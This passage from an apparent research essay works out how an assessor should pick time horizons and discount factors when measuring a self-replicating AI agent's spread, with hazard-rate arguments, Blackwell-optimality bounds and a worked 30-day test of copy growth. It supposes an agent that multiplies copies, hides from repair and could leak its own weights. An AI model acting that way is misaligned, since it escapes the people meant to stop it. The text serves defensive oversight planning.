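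The agent's planning horizon catches the one-day window here, but only because the window happens to be open already. It misses the growth completely.

The time until the next assessment plus the time needed to intervene is the only single horizon here that depends on the assessor's situation rather than the agent's. At 120 days the doubling agent has 160 copies, so she can assess the agent again and still stop it. The horizon must include the intervention time. If the agent doubled every seven days, it would have about 74,000 copies at the 90-day assessment, still well below the threshold of a million, but it would reach that threshold 26 days later, and she needs 30 days to stop it.

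The time to the danger threshold doesn't work as the horizon setting, because it differs from agent to agent. The fixed stock never reaches the threshold, so it has no horizon, while the agent with the brief window has a horizon of zero. The assessor also needs the growth rate to calculate this time, and once she has calculated it she hardly needs a score. It is better to report the time to the threshold as a result and compare it with the time she needs to intervene.

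The undiscounted limit fails for two of the three agents because it ignores the one-day window and the time the doubling agent needs to reach its ceiling.

A profile would give the assessor all the rows of the table at once. The highest level stays flat for the fixed stock, stays flat but far above the threshold for the one-day window, and climbs for the doubling stock. With a growth rate beside the profile, she can also see roughly what happens between and beyond the horizons she picked. But a profile doesn't determine what she should do. For that decision, the best horizon seems to be the time to the next assessment plus the time to intervene, with the profile as a warning about what comes afterwards.

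### Discounting by the chance of being stopped

If the assessor reads γ as a survival probability, she discounts later harm only because something might stop the agent's growth first.

The hazard rate here is the chance per day that a single event ends the growth of the whole population. Such an event could be a shutdown or the repair of a flaw that every copy relies on. Losses of individual copies already lower the growth rate, so counting them again as hazard would understate the danger.

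Fedus, Gelada and colleagues point out in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) that using a single γ amounts to assuming a known, constant risk. They take this from Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), which tries to explain why people in experiments discount as if the risk of losing a reward fell as the delay grew.

An assessor rarely knows the hazard rate. She might think it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a day, depending on whether the agent has found somewhere to hide. An obvious shortcut is to use the average, 1.05% a day.

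| Day | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 2% | Average of the two | Survival at 1.05% | Hazard rate expected if growth has lasted this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.34% |
| 498 | 0.61 | 0.00004 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.10% |

By day 498, when the doubling agent would reach the threshold, the shortcut gives a survival chance of 0.005, but the correct figure is 0.30. The shortcut fails because growth that lasts 498 days nearly always had a low hazard rate from the start. The two methods barely differ at one month, so a short test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

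In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in interest rates. He considered projects whose effects last for centuries, such as measures against climate change. Nobody knows what the interest rate will be that far ahead, and Weitzman showed that one should then average the discount factors of the possible scenarios, not their rates. The single rate equivalent to this average declines over time and approaches the lowest rate in any scenario.

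In his proof, the matching rate at any date is a weighted average of the scenarios' rates, and each scenario's weight is its probability times its discount factor up to that date. A higher-rate scenario's discount factor shrinks faster, so its share of the weight falls toward zero over time. For hazard rates, the scenario where the agent is hardest to stop therefore dominates a long forecast, even if the assessor thinks it unlikely. If she gave the 0.1% rate a probability of only one in ten, the probability that growth lasts 498 days would still be about 0.06.

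Weitzman's result depends on the uncertainty lasting. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) states this condition and uses two centuries of US interest rates to estimate the size of the effect. If an agent's hazard rate were drawn independently each day as either 0.1% or 2%, the good and bad days would even out, and the average rate would correctly give a 0.005 chance of lasting 498 days. If the rate were instead redrawn every 100 days, the chance would be about 0.04. An assessor should therefore ask how long the thing she is uncertain about will stay the same. Whether someone has stolen the agent's weights is a lasting fact, while whether an alert engineer is on duty changes from one shift to the next.

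She may also think that many hazard rates are possible, with lower ones more likely. Sozou's result, as Fedus and colleagues present it, covers the case where the hazard rate averages k and the probability of a rate falls exponentially as the rate rises. The chance of surviving t days is then 1/(1 + kt), which is 0.16 for 498 days if k is 1.05% a day.

This curve falls so slowly that the weights on all future days add up to infinity, so there is no effective horizon. Any stock that grows exponentially, however slowly, eventually grows faster than the curve falls. An assessor who weights by survival may therefore still have to choose a cut-off date. Even in the example with two rates, the doubling agent grows by 2.3% a day, faster than either hazard rate, so the expected stock keeps rising as long as the growth can continue.

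The estimated hazard rate should fall as time passes without the feared event, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) works out how. With Sozou's curve and a starting average of 1.05% a day, the expected rate halves after about 95 days and is down to 0.17% after 498. But the calculation assumes that the hazard was present throughout. If nobody tried to shut the agent down during those days, its survival is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody did.

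The reasoning can also become circular. Suppose the assessor expects to stop a dangerous agent quickly and includes this in the hazard rate. The agent's score falls because she is ready to act, and then she doesn't act because the score is low. The hazard rate should include only events that would happen regardless of the score.

Finally, the hazard rate may fall as the agent grows. One repair might remove ten copies in the same building, but is less likely to remove ten thousand spread over many networks. If the doubling agent starts with a hazard rate of 2% a day and the rate halves whenever the number of copies doubles, the probability that growth lasts 498 days is a little over 0.4, compared with 0.00004 at a constant 2%. About half of the total risk falls in the first 30 days, so the best chance of stopping this agent comes early. The hazard rate could instead rise if a large population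 attracted more attention, and a single measurement at the start can't show whether the rate will fall, rise or stay constant.

### Is any finite horizon long enough?

Ideally, an assessor could prove that looking beyond some horizon would change nothing. The best-known theorem of this kind concerns Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor γ above some level below 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*).

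The value of any fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ, so the values of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are only finitely many fixed policies, there is some discount factor above which no two policies change order, and the best policies stay the best.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value of γ above which the set of optimal policies stops changing. They show why it is hard to find by raising γ and watching for changes in the optimal policy. In one example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives a reward of 6 after one step and −8 after two, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The first action is best when γ is below 1/4, the second is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is best again above 1/2. But the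 third action, worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², ties with the first at exactly γ = 3/4, so the set of optimal policies changes there too and the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, not 1/2.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. But Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can alternate between two policies over any number of segments, with the boundaries anywhere. An assessor who builds a profile of scores from five discount factors could therefore miss a segment.

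The ranking of two agents by discounted resources can switch repeatedly as the discount factor γ rises only if the agents overtake each other over time. If one agent starts with less, overtakes the other once and stays ahead, the ranking can switch at most once, by Descartes' rule of signs. When one agent's stock is steady and the other's grows, testing a few discount factors is enough to find roughly where the switch happens.

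Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a discount factor that is certainly high enough. It uses the number of states |S|, a common denominator m for all the probabilities and rewards, and a limit r on the size of the rewards after multiplying them by m. The Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 × N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N), with N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2 × |S| × r × m^(2|S|) × 4^|S|

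For a model with only ten states, probabilities in whole percentages, and rewards between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, the guaranteed effective horizon is about 10^952 steps.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a far lower figure for the same model, about 2 × 10^23 steps. The paper shows that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials.

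That is still useless as an evaluation horizon, and better mathematics can't reduce it much further. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a model of this size where the true figure is at least 2 × 10^20 steps. Its agent can do nothing, or repeatedly give up 199 units of reward for an attempt that requires nine successes in a row, each with a chance of one in a hundred. If all nine succeed, it receives one unit per step forever. Trying is worthwhile only for an agent that counts rewards about 2 × 10^20 steps ahead, which is more than six trillion years at one step per second.

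These formulas require exact fractions with a known common denominator, and Allamigeon and colleagues note that no such bound exists without an assumption of this kind. They mention that estimating probabilities as frequencies in a dataset provides a denominator. But that denominator tends to grow with the dataset, so the guaranteed horizon gets longer as an assessor collects more data. Denis reaches a similar conclusion from an example in which an agent can stay put for a small reward or walk to a larger one. If someone picks γ without knowing the problem, the walk could always be long enough that their γ is too low.

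Above the Blackwell discount factor, the best policy for any one goal stays the same as the discount factor rises toward 1. An assessor who knew this threshold still couldn't tell from it how powerful that policy makes the agent, whether a real agent follows it, or at what discount factor the ranking of agents by POWER stops changing.

Operations researchers, who plan production and deliveries, use a more practical idea called a forecast horizon, which is a number of periods long enough that no information about later periods can change today's best decision. For example, suppose a factory pays $100 to start a production run and $1 a week to store each unit. It has orders for 60 units this week, 60 next week and 120 the week after. Storing the 120 units for even one week would cost more than starting a new run, so the factory should start one in the third week whatever happens later. Today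 it should make 120 units to cover the first two weeks, since storing 60 of them for a week is cheaper than another run. Orders from the fourth week onward don't affect this decision, so the forecast horizon is three weeks.

A forecast horizon is a point beyond which future events don't affect the best decision today. Such a point can exist when carrying goods into the future gets expensive. An AI agent's money or copies, by contrast, gain value when it carries them forward, so events in the distant future can determine whether it should spend or reinvest today. For such an agent there may be no forecast horizon.

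If an assessor can reconsider in 90 days and still undo whatever the agent has done by then, she doesn't need to know what it could do in year five to decide about the next 90 days. This is perhaps the best argument for setting the horizon to the time until the next assessment plus the time needed to intervene. The argument holds only if she can undo the results. If the agent could leak its own weights next week, nobody could take them back, and her decision today would affect every later year.

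### The case against looking far ahead

The longer the horizon, the more accurate the assessor's model needs to be. Several papers have extended the earlier result of Jiang and colleagues that planning over a shorter horizon can work better when data are scarce. One of them, *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), splits the loss from planning with an imperfect model into bias, which is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and variance, which is the loss from errors in the model. A longer horizon reduces the bias but increases the variance.

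"On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability" finds that a shorter horizon may be especially helpful when the agent can't see the full state of its surroundings. Several different situations then look the same to it, which reduces its apparent control over what happens next and evens out the differences in value that a long plan would exploit. An assessor is usually in the same position, because she sees only the accounts and machines she knows about and has to guess at the rest.

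In a second paper, *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (2025), Lefebvre and Durand separate what an agent controls from outside inputs that it doesn't. In their example, a hospital can allocate beds during a pandemic but can't control how many patients arrive. If only the model of the inputs is wrong, their upper limit on the resulting error contains the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. They also argue that the best horizon is longer in situations where the inputs are easier to predict.

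For an agent that copies itself, the inputs to a forecast include the number of vulnerable machines and the efforts of the people defending them. A long forecast may be reasonable in a sealed test network, because an assessor can know both inputs there, but she knows neither on the open internet.

But these papers are about choosing actions, where an error in either direction reduces reward. For an assessor, underestimating an agent's power is worse than overestimating it, and a shorter horizon makes her estimate steadier only by leaving out later growth. A noisy estimate that includes this growth may still be more useful to her than a precise one that omits it.

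Another objection is that small errors in the growth rate compound. Suppose the assessor estimates that ten copies are growing at 2.3% a day, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 2.6%. After 498 days there would be between 210,000 and 4.2 million copies, a twenty-fold range that seems too wide to be useful as a forecast.

She can avoid much of this problem by forecasting when the number of copies will reach a given level, instead of how many there will be at a given time. At the same growth rates, the ten copies grow to a million in 443 to 576 days. If she needs 120 days to reassess and intervene, every date in that range leaves her enough time. The range should also include uncertainty about whether growth will continue in the same way, which a confidence interval from one test doesn't measure.

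The most serious complaint about long horizons is that almost any agent eventually looks dangerous. Money in a savings account at 3% interest grows a thousandfold in 234 years. An assessor who looks far enough ahead will flag every agent that runs a profitable shop and reinvests the profits, so the measurement can't help her decide which agents to watch.

This is a good argument against reporting only whether an agent could ever cross the threshold. It is weaker against a conditional claim with a date, such as "if the copies keep doubling every 30 days and nobody removes them, they will reach a million in about 16 months". The dates for the shop and the savings account would be centuries away, so the assessor could safely put them at the bottom of her list. The claim's assumptions are also explicit, so someone who thinks the copies will run out of machines at 5,000 can dispute the assumption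 that they keep doubling.

Readers forget the conditions attached to conditional claims, so the assessor should repeat the measurement and give each result an expiry date. At growth rates of 2.0% to 2.6% a day, ten copies should become between 60 and 104 after 90 days. If she finds 200, she discovers the error in her model while the population is still far below the threshold.

An expiry date on a test result is useful only if something happens when it passes. If the operator can keep running the agent after the result expires, the assessor has in effect made a forecast with no end date. By default, the agent should then lose access to whatever it needs to grow, until someone tests it again.

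### A worked assessment

An assessor puts 40 copies of an agent on a sealed network and logs everything for 30 days. The copies set up 60 more and 20 disappear, leaving 80 running at the end. The running times of all the copies add up to 1,731 copy-days, so the copies set up new ones at a rate of 60/1,731, or 3.5% a day, and disappear at a rate of 20/1,731, or 1.2% a day.

The growth rate is the difference, 2.3% a day, so the doubling time is 30 days. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few events. If new copies and losses occur independently, the 95% interval for the growth rate is 1.3% to 3.3% a day, which gives doubling times of 53 to 21 days. Events that affect many copies at once would widen the interval.

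The danger threshold is again a million copies. Going from 80 copies to a million takes 13.6 doublings, which is 408 days at the central estimate and 284 or 727 days at the ends of the interval.

She also wants a cautious figure, because the losses in her test depended partly on how she set up the network, and models may get better at avoiding them. If the copies had no losses and set up successors at 4.3% a day, the top of the interval for that rate, they would reach a million after 217 days.

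Her team has practised an intervention. It took 10 days to notice the copies, 5 to agree on what to do and 30 to remove them, 45 in all. On the cautious figure, they would have to begin an intervention by day 172. Another test takes 30 days and its analysis takes 15, so the test has to start by day 127, and she sets the expiry date at day 120.

| Quantity | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Stock | 80 copies |
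| Growth rate | 2.3% a day (95% interval 1.3% to 3.3%) |
| Loss rate of individual copies | 1.2% a day, already subtracted from the growth rate |
| Time to a million copies | 408 days (284 to 727), or 217 on the cautious figure |
| Time needed to intervene | 45 days |
| Expiry date | Day 120, unless a new test has started |

These figures hold only if suitable machines remain as easy to find as they were on the test network. The result should expire early if the operator installs a newer model, gives the agent access to more systems or deploys many more copies than she tested. A larger group could exceed a critical population and grow faster. The table also doesn't cover brief windows, so she would need a separate list of anything the agent could do immediately with its current access, however few copies there are.

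She might add the chance that something else ends the growth first. If the hazard rate for the whole population is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a day, the copies have about a 41% chance of lasting the 217 days. She would report this separately and not use it to postpone the expiry date, because if the low rate is the true one, the copies have an 80% chance of lasting that long, and a later date would leave her team too little time.

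The assessor could reach a different decision from the same table. If the 80 copies had been doubling every week, they would reach a million in 95 days even on the central estimate. Subtracting 45 days for the intervention and 45 for another test leaves five days. She would have almost no room for a delay or an error in the growth rate, so she should restrict the agent now instead of waiting for a second measurement.
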